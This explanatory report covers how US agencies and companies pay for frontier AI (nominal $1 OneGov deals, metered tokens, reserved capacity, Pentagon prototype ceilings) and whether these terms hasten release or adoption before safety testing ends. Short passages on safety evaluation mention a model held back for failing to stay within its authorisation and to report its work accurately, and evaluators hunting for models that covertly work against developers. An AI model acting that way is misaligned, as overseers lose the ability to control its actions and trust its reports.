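# How Governments and Enterprises Pay for Frontier AI, and Whether Payment Terms Encourage Early Deployment

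## What buyers pay for, and when a model counts as deployed

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, develop such models and charge governments and businesses for access. The terms range from a fixed monthly fee per employee to a charge for every word the model reads and writes. Developers also test their models for dangers before selling them, and a new model earns nothing from customers during testing. Some payment terms might therefore lead a developer to cut testing short, or lead a buyer to start using a model before anyone has finished checking it. It is hard to study whether any of them actually do.

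### Tokens, computing power and sellers

Language models process text in tokens, which are often short words or pieces of longer ones. The model runs a large calculation on specialised chips to produce each token of an answer. Each use therefore costs the developer money for chip time and electricity, whereas an extra use of ordinary software costs its maker almost nothing.

The cost of serving a single request now varies widely because of agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps, sometimes for hours, with little supervision. *The end of tokenmaxxing?*, in The Business Times, dates the change to late 2025 and early 2026, when agents that write and debug code improved sharply. GitHub, Microsoft's platform for programmers, told customers that a quick question and a coding session of several hours could cost them the same, and that it had been absorbing much of the difference.

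Developers sell access to their models directly, mainly through subscriptions and APIs. Individuals buy subscriptions for themselves, and organisations buy them by the "seat" (one employee with an account). An API lets a customer's own software send text to the model and get an answer back. Cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google also sell access to the same models, and add the charge to the customer's existing bill for storage and computing. Revenue figures from these cloud sales are easy to misread because, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, Anthropic and OpenAI count them differently. When a customer buys $1 of tokens through a cloud partner, Anthropic books the whole dollar as revenue, while OpenAI books only its own share of about 20 cents.

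Resellers buy access to a model and sell it on, either as plain licences or inside their own products. When a buyer goes through any middleman, its payment terms can differ from those under which the developer is paid, and the developer decides when to release the model.

### Seven ways of paying

A flat fee is a fixed charge per user, organisation or period that doesn't vary with use within stated limits. The seller loses out if people use the model heavily, because the extra tokens take computing power but bring in no extra revenue, and the buyer wastes money on any seats that go unused. Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, has compared an unlimited plan to an unlimited electricity plan. Many sellers now limit how much use the flat fee covers. Anthropic's paid tiers, for example, include a quantity of credits, and the customer pays for any use beyond that.

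A nominal-price offer is a flat fee near zero for a limited term, such as $1 per agency per year. The developer pays nearly all the cost of use, however high. The buyer risks almost no money during the term, but it does not know what the price will be afterward, when its staff may have built their work around the model.

Under metered pricing, the buyer pays for each unit used, usually per million tokens. The buyer bears the risk of heavy use, and some large buyers have responded by setting limits. Uber limits each employee to $1,500 a month for each of certain AI coding tools, and Walmart has capped staff use of an in-house agent. The developer bears the risk of light use, because a customer can send fewer requests next month. An analyst speaking in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* called the company's revenue repeatable "but not necessarily contractual".

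Buyers of reserved capacity pay for a guaranteed amount of model throughput for a period, whether or not they use it. Microsoft sells it in "provisioned throughput units". The customer chooses a number of units, and Microsoft holds that much processing capacity and charges for it by the hour until the customer deletes the set-up. A customer who needs more capacity must buy more units, which may not be available. Customers can get a lower rate by committing for a month or a year through what Microsoft calls a reservation, but the reservation does not itself guarantee capacity. The units and the discount carry over between models, so when a buyer adds a newly released model of a supported kind, the existing reservation covers it automatically.

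The consultancy Bain found that about four in five vendors introducing AI pricing use capacity pricing, often under the label "usage-based". The customer buys a fixed quantity and gets no refund for what it leaves unused. Bain's figures cover software companies that sell AI products, a much wider group than the frontier developers.

Committed spend is a promise to buy a minimum amount over a term in return for a discount. Under a take-or-pay contract, the buyer owes the minimum even if it uses less, so it bears the risk of low use up to that amount. It also pays for any use above the minimum. According to Redress Compliance, a consultancy that negotiates software contracts, both tokens and capacity reservations on Microsoft's cloud count towards a customer's overall cloud commitment. A buyer that is behind on that commitment therefore has a reason to spend more on AI simply to meet it.

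A milestone payment is a sum the buyer pays when it accepts an agreed deliverable, such as a prototype. It is better suited to development contracts than to contracts for access alone. The sum does not change with use, so the seller bears the extra cost if the work takes more tokens than planned and keeps the savings if it takes fewer. The choice of milestone matters a great deal, because the parties can tie payment to a working demonstration or to a finished safety test.

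Under outcome-based pricing, the buyer pays only when the system achieves a defined result. The seller covers the cost of failed attempts and heavy use, and earns little if the buyer brings it few cases. Bain distinguishes outcomes, such as a qualified sales lead, from outputs, such as a recommended lead, which the buyer pays for even if it proves worthless. Only about 10% of the companies Bain looked at rely on outcome-based pricing, while roughly 55% charge for output and 35% for effort, for instance by the token. Customer support is the only field where outcome-based pricing has become established, because both sides can see whether a conversation resolved the customer's problem.

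### What a safety evaluation tests, and when it is complete

A safety evaluation tests a model for dangerous capabilities, misaligned behaviour (acting against the intentions of its developer or user) and weak safeguards. To measure dangerous capabilities, testers give the model tasks that would be useful to an attacker. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches OpenAI's threshold for "critical" cyber capability if it can find unknown vulnerabilities in secure systems on its own, or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets with little or no human guidance.

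Tests for misalignment examine how a model behaves. OpenAI held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on telling users what work it had done, CBS News reported in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Staff and paid outsiders test safeguards by trying to persuade the model to break its restrictions.

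Developers run these tests themselves and have recently let more outside evaluators take part. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and named SecureBio and Accenture as further evaluators. It also required that evaluators hold no equity in the company they examine. OpenAI has signed agreements with four organisations, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research will look for models that covertly work against their developers, METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. Government agencies also test some models. A buyer can add tests on its own data and systems, which the developer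 cannot run.

No common list of tests defines when a developer has finished testing. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or SB 53, requires large developers to write and publish their own safety frameworks. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), they must also publish a transparency report by the time they deploy a new model, and justify any "material modification" of the framework within 30 days. Testing is therefore complete when it meets the developer's own published standard.

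Those standards differ a good deal. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement capabilities, and requires sufficient safeguards before a model that reaches High is deployed. According to the full *Preparedness Framework*, an internal safety group recommends the safeguards, OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decision.

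The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July does not specify in advance which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. The company writes that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on them. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer judge whether a risk assessment is adequate. Anthropic issues full risk reports every three to six months, independent of model releases, but a significantly more capable model requires a separate analysis when it is released publicly. The policy requires outside review when a report covers a model above a high capability threshold and the public version omits important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an Anthropic governance body that approves the choice of reviewers, can also require an outside review of any report, public or private. Reviewers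 have 30 days to comment, and this period may begin after the board has received the report.

The standard can also change while a model is in testing. Anthropic issued five versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) between late February and early July 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the company originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next capability level. In the current version, Anthropic's firmest promise to delay applies when it has a clear lead over its competitors. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace.

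A developer can thus release "too early" either by skipping a test that its framework requires or by rewriting the framework to require less. A record of missed tests would reveal only the first. A completed test can also be a poor one. Anthropic's policy page (2026) includes an October 2024 admission that the company finished a round of evaluations three days late, using the extra time to draw out the model's abilities more fully, and that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques such as letting the model reason step by step. The company then lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six to avoid rushed work. This may have improved the testing, even though a longer interval looks less strict.

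### From internal use to adoption

"Deployment" has several meanings in this field. OpenAI uses "internal deployment" to mean its own employees' use of a model for practical work. Microsoft uses "deployment" for each instance of a model that a customer sets up in its cloud account. A ministry that has "deployed AI" has given its officials access to it. It helps to distinguish a developer's decision to make a model available to some or all customers (release) from a buyer's decision to use the model in its own operations (adoption).

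Developers use a model internally well before they release it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages (research in sealed-off environments, internal deployment, and external deployment) and requires a safety review before a model advances from one to the next. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also includes a review before internal deployment, and it treats catastrophic harm from several forms of misalignment as more likely in internal use than in external use. Customers don't pay for internal deployment, so payment terms can affect it only indirectly, by making the developer hurry to reach external deployment.

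Release often begins with a few customers. OpenAI first released GPT-6 Astra to a selected group, according to The AZB's *OpenAI Begins Rolling Out GPT-6 as AI Safety Concerns Grow*. The practice goes back to 2019, when OpenAI published GPT-2 in steps, pausing after each to look for misuse. In 2020 it offered GPT-3 only through an API. OpenAI (2024) later explained that selling access would help pay for research and safety work, and that the company could restrict access if harmful uses appeared. A limited release can therefore be both a test and a source of income, which makes it hard to say when a model left evaluation and entered the market.

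Adoption comes last, sometimes months later. A careful buyer runs a pilot and its own tests before routine use. Some payment terms remove the purchase decision that might have prompted those checks. If a reservation already covers the new model, nobody has to approve new spending.

### Two pressures

Developers are under pressure to release early because a new model earns no revenue until it is out and rivals may release first. Buyers can feel pressure to adopt early when prepaid capacity is sitting idle or a discounted introductory term is about to end. Pressure can also come from the buyer's own managers. The Business Times describes companies that ranked employees on leaderboards by how many tokens they used, whether or not the work was useful, a practice called "tokenmaxxing".

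People often confuse a model's release with its adoption by customers. A $1 offer may lead a whole agency to adopt a model that has been on sale for six months, without changing any release date. A developer may rush out a model to beat a competitor while most of its customers stay on the old version. Expected adoption speed does affect the pressure to release early, because a developer that expects buyers to switch within days loses more by waiting than one whose customers take a year.

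### The study that would settle the question

The ideal study would randomly assign payment terms to comparable models. Before testing, each developer would file a list of its planned evaluations and how long it expected each to take. Researchers would then record the days spent on each evaluation, the tests still unfinished at limited release and at general release, and any changes to the safety framework. A second experiment would study adoption by giving similar agencies or business units the same model on different payment terms, then recording when routine use began and what each had tested by then. Researchers would follow the models afterwards in both experiments, because dropping a test matters less if it would have found nothing.

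Nobody is likely to run the first experiment, because there are few frontier developers and each sells the same model under several payment structures at once. No metered-only model exists to compare with a flat-fee one. The closest substitute is to compare developers that rely mainly on different payment terms, or one developer before and after a switch. Anthropic, for example, had moved business customers towards billing by actual use by April 2026. But in the same months, demand for its products was surging, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and rewriting its safety policy, so a change in its testing time would have at least four possible explanations.

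The available evidence covers parts of the problem. Contracts and procurement rules show what buyers agreed to pay for, but rarely how long a developer tested the model. Developers explain their own releases and delays, but they have an interest in how those explanations are received. Public records give release dates but don't list the tests still unfinished at release. Economic models and laboratory experiments can isolate the effect of a payment term, but only in a simplified setting. Researchers have measured how payment terms affected safety work in other industries, where the products and regulators are different.

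## How governments pay for frontier models

In August 2025 a US federal agency could give its whole staff ChatGPT for a dollar a year. Since October 2026 it has had to pay per token, at half the usual rate. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates many common purchases for other agencies, arranged both prices through OneGov. It launched that programme in April 2025 to stop agencies from buying the same software separately at different prices. The Pentagon also makes its own purchases through prototype agreements, which have far larger headline figures.

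### A dollar per agency

OpenAI made the first nominal-price offer, for ChatGPT Enterprise, its version for large organisations. The GSA announced that each participating agency would pay $1 for a year and get unlimited use of OpenAI's advanced models for a further 60 days. Anthropic followed within a week, offering up to a year of Claude for $1 to Congress and the courts as well as to executive agencies, according to the GSA (2025). Google then priced Gemini at $0.47 per agency, in an offer the GSA described as valid through 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI charged $0.42 for 18 months of its model Grok, which the GSA called the longest term it had yet agreed for AI.

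Each price covered a whole agency, regardless of its size. (Some later news reports gave the Claude price as $1 per user, but the GSA announced it as a price per agency.) By May 2026 agencies had placed more than 120 orders for OneGov's AI offers, which gave about 3.4 million people access to the tools, a GSA official said in FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending, but behavioral dependency might lock in*. At a dollar or less each, 120 orders would come to about $120. Fewer people use the tools than have access to them. OpenAI put its own government users at just over a million, including those in state and local governments.

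Besides covering the cost of use, Anthropic promised technical support to help agencies start using Claude quickly, and xAI assigned engineers to do the same for Grok.

The $1 price could not have sped up the original release of ChatGPT Enterprise, only its adoption, because the GSA had added ChatGPT to its contract with Carahsoft, a large reseller of government software, 14 months earlier, in June 2024. Later models are different because Anthropic's offer included its frontier models "with continuous updates as new capabilities are released". An agency that signed up in August 2025 could therefore receive models that did not yet exist without approving another purchase, much as a Microsoft customer's reservation carries over to a new model.

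### The protests at the Government Accountability Office

Ask Sage, a small company that sells AI services to government, objected within days, filing protests against the OpenAI and Anthropic offers on 15 August 2025. It filed them with the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the congressional watchdog that hears complaints about federal contracts. Ask Sage had a commercial interest in objecting, because its own platform gave parts of the military access to commercial models and a $1 rival is hard to compete with. Washington Technology's *Ask Sage protests a third OneGov AI agreement* (2025) reports that a third protest, against the Gemini price, raised the same basic issues.

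Two of the objections were about price. Nicolas Chaillan, Ask Sage's chief executive and a former chief software officer of the Air Force, complained in Washington Technology's *Protest hits GSA’s $1-a-year agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic* (2025) that agencies had "no clear understanding of year two, three, four or five". He also argued that federal rules require the government to pay commercial prices for commercial products, based on a catalogue or the market. He accepted that the government could negotiate volume discounts, but did not understand how the GSA's lawyers had approved these prices.

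Ask Sage also objected on security grounds. Chaillan said that the $1 products were ordinary commercial versions that had not gone through FedRAMP, the federal security approval process for cloud services, and that agencies would still pay regular fees for secure models. If so, the low price encouraged agencies to use the version that had received less security review. The complaint fits ChatGPT best. OpenAI was not on the FedRAMP marketplace at the time, though it had said in January 2025 that it was working towards approval. Anthropic's offer, by contrast, included Claude for Government, which the GSA said could handle work at FedRAMP's High level. The Grok offer included an "upgrade path" to subscriptions in line with FedRAMP, so the basic $0.42 product evidently did not meet that standard. FedRAMP examines how well a cloud service protects data, but does not test a model for dangerous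 capabilities or misaligned behaviour. A product could therefore pass FedRAMP before its safety evaluation was finished, or complete its safety evaluation without having passed FedRAMP.

The GAO dismissed Ask Sage's protests over the OpenAI and Anthropic offers on 18 December 2025 without ruling on their merits. *Ask Sage, Inc* (2025) explains that the GAO reviews contract awards and generally leaves later changes to the agency that manages the contract. The GSA had created the $1 offer by revising the price list in its existing contract with Carahsoft. Ask Sage argued that the change was large enough to count as new work, which the GAO does sometimes review. But only an actual or prospective bidder can make that argument, and Ask Sage sold its products through Carahsoft, which made it a supplier rather than a bidder. Chaillan told Washington Technology (*GAO dismisses protests challenging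 GSA's $1 Gen AI pacts*, 2025) that the government was using "exploitative loopholes" to get around competition law.

The GAO therefore left open whether a $1 price satisfies the commercial pricing rules. The GSA can also still accept similar offers quickly, because a reseller's contract can list hundreds of companies' products and adding a new price requires only a contract modification.

Chaillan's point about later years held up well. In August 2026, weeks before the three largest offers were due to end, FedScoop looked for renewal terms on the pages of Carahsoft, the reseller. Google's customers would have to renew at a price per user. OpenAI's subscriptions would not renew automatically, and the price would depend on the number of users. Anthropic's page listed only the end date. A month later, OpenAI dropped per-user pricing for government, so an agency that had used Carahsoft's page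 to budget for an OpenAI renewal would have planned for per-user charges that no longer applied.

### From the dollar to the token

OpenAI's new agreement runs from 1 October 2026 to 31 December 2028. The GSA announced that agencies get 50% off token-based use of ChatGPT models, with no minimum order or spending commitment. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) adds that the company is waiving a licence fee of $15 per user per month. The offer also covers state, local and tribal governments, bringing the eligible workforce to about 23 million people.

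OpenAI offers Daybreak Blue, its access scheme for cyber defenders, to every verified government body at half price. But Daybreak Red, which covers advanced vulnerability research and checking whether an exploit works, requires a separate request and costs the standard commercial rate.

Anthropic's new terms, which came on 27 October, give federal, state, local, tribal and territorial governments 40% off tokens for eligible Claude models, again with no minimum, according to MeriTalk's *GSA Expands Claude OneGov Deal With 40% Token-Usage Discount*. The earlier $1 offer was due to end on 10 August 2026, according to a Carahsoft purchase guide. The end date then moved to 30 September, and Anthropic finally extended the offer to 31 October, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*.

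Google has kept its nominal price of $0.47, extending the offer from 30 September to 15 November and then to 28 February 2027, according to FedScoop's *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*. The price list in GSA's *Buy SI* ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the administration's name for AI), updated on 25 November 2026, includes both the old and new pricing structures. Gemini, Grok and the search product Perplexity each cost less than 50 cents per agency until February or March 2027, while ChatGPT and Claude are sold at discounted token prices until December 2028 and January 2029.

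For a few months, then, some developers charge agencies near-zero flat fees while others charge the same agencies by usage. A researcher could compare how soon agencies give staff access to each new model under the two structures. The comparison would be rough, because the products differ and many employees already had a favourite before the prices diverged, but it would still be closer to an experiment than most of what the private market offers.

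Laura Stanton, who runs the GSA's purchasing arm, explained the change when the agency announced the OpenAI deal. She said the cheap offers existed because agencies wanted to try the technology before a lengthy acquisition, and that paying for actual use was the logical next step once AI had become part of regular operations.

Agencies now pay for heavy use. Forrester analyst Tracy Woo warned in FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* that a few heavy users can account for a disproportionate share of the bill. The GSA advises agencies to set usage limits and read their consumption reports, and OpenAI has promised spending controls.

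In FedScoop's *The government is buying AI by the token. It should buy results*, former Defense Department official Savan Kong points out that a developer earns more when a task takes more tokens, whether or not the answer is any good. He cites a CNN report about a chatbot that misidentified a Chinese ship's cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst used AI again to turn the finding into a formal intelligence report, and armed personnel were preparing to board the ship before officials looked closely. The tokens used for that report cost the same as they would have for a correct one. Kong wants each large AI order to name a measure of success, a baseline and an independent party to do the measuring. This would make evaluation part of the purchase, which neither a $1 fee nor a token discount does.

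### What the savings figures measure

In September 2026 the GSA put OneGov's total savings at about $1.68 billion, of which $1.4 billion came from AI agreements. By late October its figures had risen to more than $1.8 billion in total and about $1.6 billion from AI agreements. The GSA did not say in the September announcement what prices it had measured the savings against.

The GSA said the AI agreements had expanded access for roughly 3.5 million federal employees, so the estimated saving of $1.4 billion works out at $400 each. OpenAI's usual licence fee is $15 a month, or $180 a year, before any usage charges, and many employees could use more than one developer's product. The total is therefore about equal to ordinary commercial prices multiplied by the number of people with access. If the GSA did calculate it that way, much of the saving is money that agencies would never have spent,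 because few of them would have bought full-price licences for everybody. Another GSA estimate, with a clearer baseline, is that agencies can save 70% to 90% on tools they already use, according to FedScoop's *GSA’s OneGov strategy won quick raves from federal IT leaders*.

Anthropic expects its new agreement to save the government $1 billion. Because pricing is metered, the savings depend on how much Claude agencies buy. If the savings come entirely from the 40% discount, agencies would have to use $2.5 billion worth of Claude at list price and pay Anthropic $1.5 billion for it.

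### Review before adoption

An agency that wants new software normally has to find the money, explain what the software is for and compare it with the alternatives. When a model is priced at $1, the agency has almost no money to find. A budget review gives someone with the power to refuse a reason to ask what the agency will do with the model and whether anybody has tried it. It is not a safety evaluation, though, and a finance officer is unlikely to discover that a model misleads its users.

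The GSA still tells agencies that a cloud provider must have FedRAMP approval or be in the process of getting it, and that they should ask their security staff about an authority to operate, an agency's formal permission to run a system. It also recommends starting with a small group of users and measuring the results before making a large purchase. These steps depend on the agency's own staff and time, while the developers' free training and engineers mainly help get the product into use.

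The orders placed by May 2026 gave access to an average of about 28,000 people each, so they don't look much like small trials. Some agencies may have opened accounts in stages, so it's unclear how many skipped a pilot, but when the price is per agency, there is no financial reason to start with a small group. Prices may also discourage testing. The GSA lists a platform called USAi as an evaluation suite, and agencies pay a platform fee plus the cost of use. In late 2026 an agency would probably pay more to evaluate models there than to give Gemini to its entire staff.

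Even so, the GSA's case for cheap trials is reasonable. An agency that has spent a dollar on a model can drop it more easily than one that has spent millions on licences and has a motive to overlook its faults. Geoffrey Sage, a NASA procurement official, said at an event that the offers had helped his agency "prove value" and balance speed against cost, according to FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals* (2026). At the same event, Anil Chaudhry, an AI adviser at the Transportation Department, encouraged employees to take an "educated risk that we can walk back".

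Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, thinks it gets harder for agencies to give up an AI tool with every month of use. Staff store projects in the tool and arrange their work around it, so leaving means undoing those habits as well as paying for a replacement. She notes that federal procurement rules already include a warning about "buying-in", where a seller bids below cost and expects to recover the money from later work. She thinks agencies had the most bargaining power before the first renewal and should have used it to set later prices and secure their right to leave.

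The new terms make cost part of the decision again. OpenAI describes its 2026 offer as "agency-funded", meaning that each agency places and pays for its own order. But by then, some agencies had used ChatGPT for over a year. Because the earlier price was near zero, their budget review came after adoption instead of before it, and finance officers had to decide whether to keep paying for something that staff relied on, which is harder to refuse than a new purchase.

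It is less clear how much the price alone sped up adoption, because OneGov also gave agencies a ready-made contract. Brian Peltier, the chief AI officer at the Social Security Administration, praised it because agencies could bring in products already on the marketplace more quickly. That benefit might have been the same at $10 a seat. Mike Horton, formerly the acting chief AI officer at the Transportation Department, wanted contracts with a statement of work written for his own agency, so that he could hold the supplier to it. A single agreement for the whole government is poorly suited to specifying one department's tests.

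### The Pentagon's $200 million ceilings

The Defense Department's 2025 agreements look much bigger. Its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) signed with OpenAI in June and with Anthropic, Google and xAI in July to develop AI agents for military and administrative work. The CDAO (2025) announced that each award had a $200 million ceiling.

A ceiling is the most the Pentagon can spend under an agreement, and it doesn't guarantee the company any money. The four awards would total $800 million only if the CDAO exercised every option, as Breaking Defense reported in *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief*. At signing, the Pentagon obligated, or legally committed, $1,999,998 each to OpenAI and Anthropic, about 1% of each company's ceiling.

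Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025) contrasted OpenAI's award with other large technology contracts, in which the Pentagon guarantees a small part of the headline sum and spreads the rest over years of options. The award has since come to resemble those contracts. HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a commercial copy of the federal award data, shows that by 31 March 2026 the potential value on record had grown by one dollar, to $1,999,999, and the end date had moved from June 2026 to June 2027. Anthropic's award has the same opening obligation and an end date in July 2027, according to HigherGov's *HQ08832590014*, last updated in August 2025. OpenAI was already reporting $10 billion in annualised revenue when it signed, so $2 million by itself could hardly have changed its release plans.

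The Pentagon described both awards as "fixed amount, prototype, other transaction" agreements. Other transactions are flexible contracts, exempt from most of the usual procurement rules, that the military often uses for prototypes. In a fixed-amount agreement, the parties set the sum in advance, and the government usually pays it as the company completes agreed milestones. The Pentagon is therefore most likely paying by milestone, with no separate charge for use, although the award data do not list the deliverables or payment dates. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) covers contract records that The Intercept obtained by suing the government, and those records may provide further detail.

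A company that gets $2 million for a prototype and hopes for another $198 million has good reason to show something impressive before the agreement ends. Unless the milestones include a finished safety evaluation, time spent on one delays the payment and perhaps any larger order that follows. OpenAI got an extra year, so at least its original end date could be moved.

### Later defence agreements

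US Cyber Command signed a one-year agreement with OpenAI in October 2025 for "AI platform training". The agreement was worth up to $3.5 million, and Cyber Command obligated all of it, according to HigherGov's *HB00012690001*. That was more than the government had obligated under OpenAI's $200 million award by March 2026.

The Pentagon has made frontier models available far beyond the prototype projects. In May 2026 it agreed terms with eight companies, including OpenAI and Google, for AI on classified networks (TechSpot, *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*). In August it added ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil, a portal for more than 3 million military and civilian personnel that had opened with Gemini (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Kong puts the portal's users at about 1.7 million and complains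 that such figures don't show whether the answers were right.

In September 2026 the CDAO began testing outcome-based pricing in a related market, through a pilot with the firm Red Cell Partners that pays AI vendors only for the costs they eliminate. Kong favours this approach but has found no government agreement that prices access to a frontier model by results, and he describes several difficulties. A vendor paid for each predicted aircraft fault would predict too many. Someone other than the vendor has to count the results. The benefit may also take months to appear in maintenance records, while tokens are billed monthly.

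The main agreements with known payment terms compare as follows.

| Buyer and product | Structure | Price | Term | What triggers payment | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal agencies, ChatGPT (2025) | Nominal-price offer | $1 per agency | August 2025 to September 2026 | Placing an order | GSA; FedScoop |
| Federal agencies, Congress and courts, Claude (2025) | Nominal-price offer | $1 per agency | August 2025 to October 2026 | Placing an order | GSA; FedScoop |
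| Federal agencies, Gemini | Nominal-price offer | $0.47 per agency | August 2025 to February 2027 | Placing an order | GSA; FedScoop |
| Federal agencies, Grok | Nominal-price offer | $0.42 per agency | 18 months, to March 2027 | Placing an order | GSA |
| Federal, state, local and tribal governments, ChatGPT (2026) | Metered pricing | 50% off tokens, no licence fee | October 2026 to December 2028 | Each token used | GSA; OpenAI |
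| Federal, state, local, tribal and territorial governments, Claude (2026) | Metered pricing | 40% off tokens | October 2026 to January 2029 | Each token used | GSA; MeriTalk |
| Pentagon, OpenAI prototype | Fixed amount under a ceiling | About $2 million obligated; $200 million ceiling | June 2025 to June 2027 | Probably agreed milestones | HigherGov |
| Pentagon, Anthropic prototype | Fixed amount under a ceiling | About $2 million obligated at signing; $200 million ceiling | July 2025 to July 2027, as first agreed | Probably agreed milestones | HigherGov |
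| Pentagon, Red Cell Partners pilot (AI services) | Outcome-based pricing | Depends on savings | From September 2026 | Costs eliminated | FedScoop |

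## How enterprises pay for frontier models

Private companies began moving from flat fees to tokens about six months before federal agencies did, and they had been paying much more than a dollar. Customers of Claude Enterprise, Anthropic's plan for large organisations, used to pay a fixed price of up to $200 a month for each user, which included a quantity of discounted tokens. In April 2026, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Hiked the Price for Power Users*, Anthropic switched to a seat fee of $20 a month plus a separate charge for usage. GitHub scheduled Copilot, its coding assistant, to move to token-based credits on 1 June. TechRadar's *The way we use and pay for AI is changing* reports that Anthropic then announced that from 15 June it would remove agents from its ordinary Claude subscriptions and charge for them from a metered pool of credits.

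According to Anthropic's *How am I billed for my Enterprise plan?*, older flat-fee seats convert to the new pricing at the next renewal, so a company that signed a one-year contract in March 2026 could keep its flat fee until March 2027. The new seat fee covers access to Claude but no tokens. Customers who sign up online buy credits in advance, and when the credits run out, Claude stops working for the whole organisation until somebody buys more. Those who go through Anthropic's sales staff get a monthly invoice. Both groups can set spending limits for the organisation and for each user.

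### Why long-running agents broke the flat fee

An example shows the seller's difficulty. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a price of $10 per million input tokens (what the model reads) and $50 per million output tokens (what it writes). At those rates, a 1,000-token question with a 500-token answer costs 3.5 cents. Suppose instead that an agent takes 200 steps to fix a program, and at each step it rereads 100,000 tokens of code, instructions and earlier results, then writes 1,000 tokens. OpenAI charges $1 per million tokens for "cached" input (text the model has recently processed). Even if all the rereading qualifies for that rate, the session costs $30, about as much as 850 short questions. A user who runs seven such sessions in a month uses $210 worth of tokens.

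The seller's costs are lower than its list prices, but under the flat fee, light users had been paying for heavy ones, and agents greatly increased how much the heavy users consumed. Sellers could have kept absorbing the extra cost to embed their products deeper in customers' businesses. But The Business Times notes that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public, which brought more scrutiny of their expenses.

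A buyer's bill can also rise even if the listed price stays the same. With Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic changed the tokenizer, which divides text into tokens. The change raised some customers' bills by as much as 27%, according to TechRadar.

Surveys suggest that sellers are adding consumption-based charges to their older pricing more often than replacing it. A July 2026 study by the investment firm Iconiq found that consumption-based pricing had risen from 35% to 42% in the second quarter, according to IT Brew's *In 2026, IT pros managed a blur of AI pricing*. Seat-based and outcome-based pricing rose too, which suggests that many companies charge in more than one way. Bain found that about one in five software companies built around AI from the start still relies mostly on seat-based pricing. Neither set of figures shows what share of buyers' spending falls under each type of pricing. Microsoft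 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software, had more than 20 million paid seats in April 2026, according to Marketing Brew's *How brands and agencies are grappling with rising enterprise AI costs*.

### Reserving capacity

Reserved capacity suits a company whose product depends on a model, such as a booking assistant that mustn't slow down when the cloud is busy. On Microsoft's Azure cloud, the customer first works out how many units of capacity it needs, using the throughput per unit that Microsoft publishes for each model. For GPT-5, one unit handles 4,750 input tokens a minute, and each output token counts as eight input tokens because generating output takes more processing than reading input. A service with 47,000 input tokens and 6,000 output tokens a minute therefore needs capacity for 95,000 input tokens a minute, or 20 units.

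The customer then sets up the model with 20 units, which succeeds only if the region has enough capacity. The customer pays the full hourly rate until it buys a reservation, which lowers the rate. Microsoft advises customers to set up the model before buying a reservation because they could otherwise pay for units they can't use.

Each hour, Microsoft compares the units a customer has deployed with the units it has reserved. The customer loses any reserved units it hasn't deployed and can't carry them over to a busier hour. Microsoft lets the customer cancel up to $50,000 of commitments in any 12-month period. When requests exceed the capacity, the system rejects the excess unless the customer has arranged for it to spill over to a metered deployment.

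Amazon sells frontier models through Bedrock, a service of its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Customers on Bedrock's Reserved tier reserve capacity in tokens per minute, with separate amounts for input and output, according to AWS's *Service tiers for optimizing performance and cost*. Google sells capacity in "generative AI scale units" (GSUs). One GSU handles 3,360 tokens a second on Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older model, according to Google Cloud's *Use Provisioned Throughput*. Google's orders can take from a few minutes to a few weeks to process, and Google Cloud's *Purchase Provisioned Throughput* states that customers can't cancel mid-term.

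| | Azure | Amazon Bedrock | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Provisioned throughput unit; tokens per unit vary by model | 1,000 tokens per minute | Generative AI scale unit; tokens per unit vary by model |
| Smallest purchase | 15 units for recent OpenAI models, if Microsoft may process requests in any region | 100,000 input and 10,000 output tokens per minute | Varies by model |
| Term | By the hour, or one month or one year at a discount | One or three months | One week (Google's own models only), one month, three months or one year |
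| Unused capacity | Customer loses it each hour | Customer still pays the fixed price | Customer still pays for the full term |
| Excess demand | Rejected, or metered if the customer sets that up | Metered automatically | Metered by default; customer can choose rejection |
| Newer models | Reservation covers any supported model | AWS adds models to the tier one at a time | Customer can switch to another model from the same publisher, usually within 10 business days |
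| Source | Microsoft | AWS | Google Cloud |

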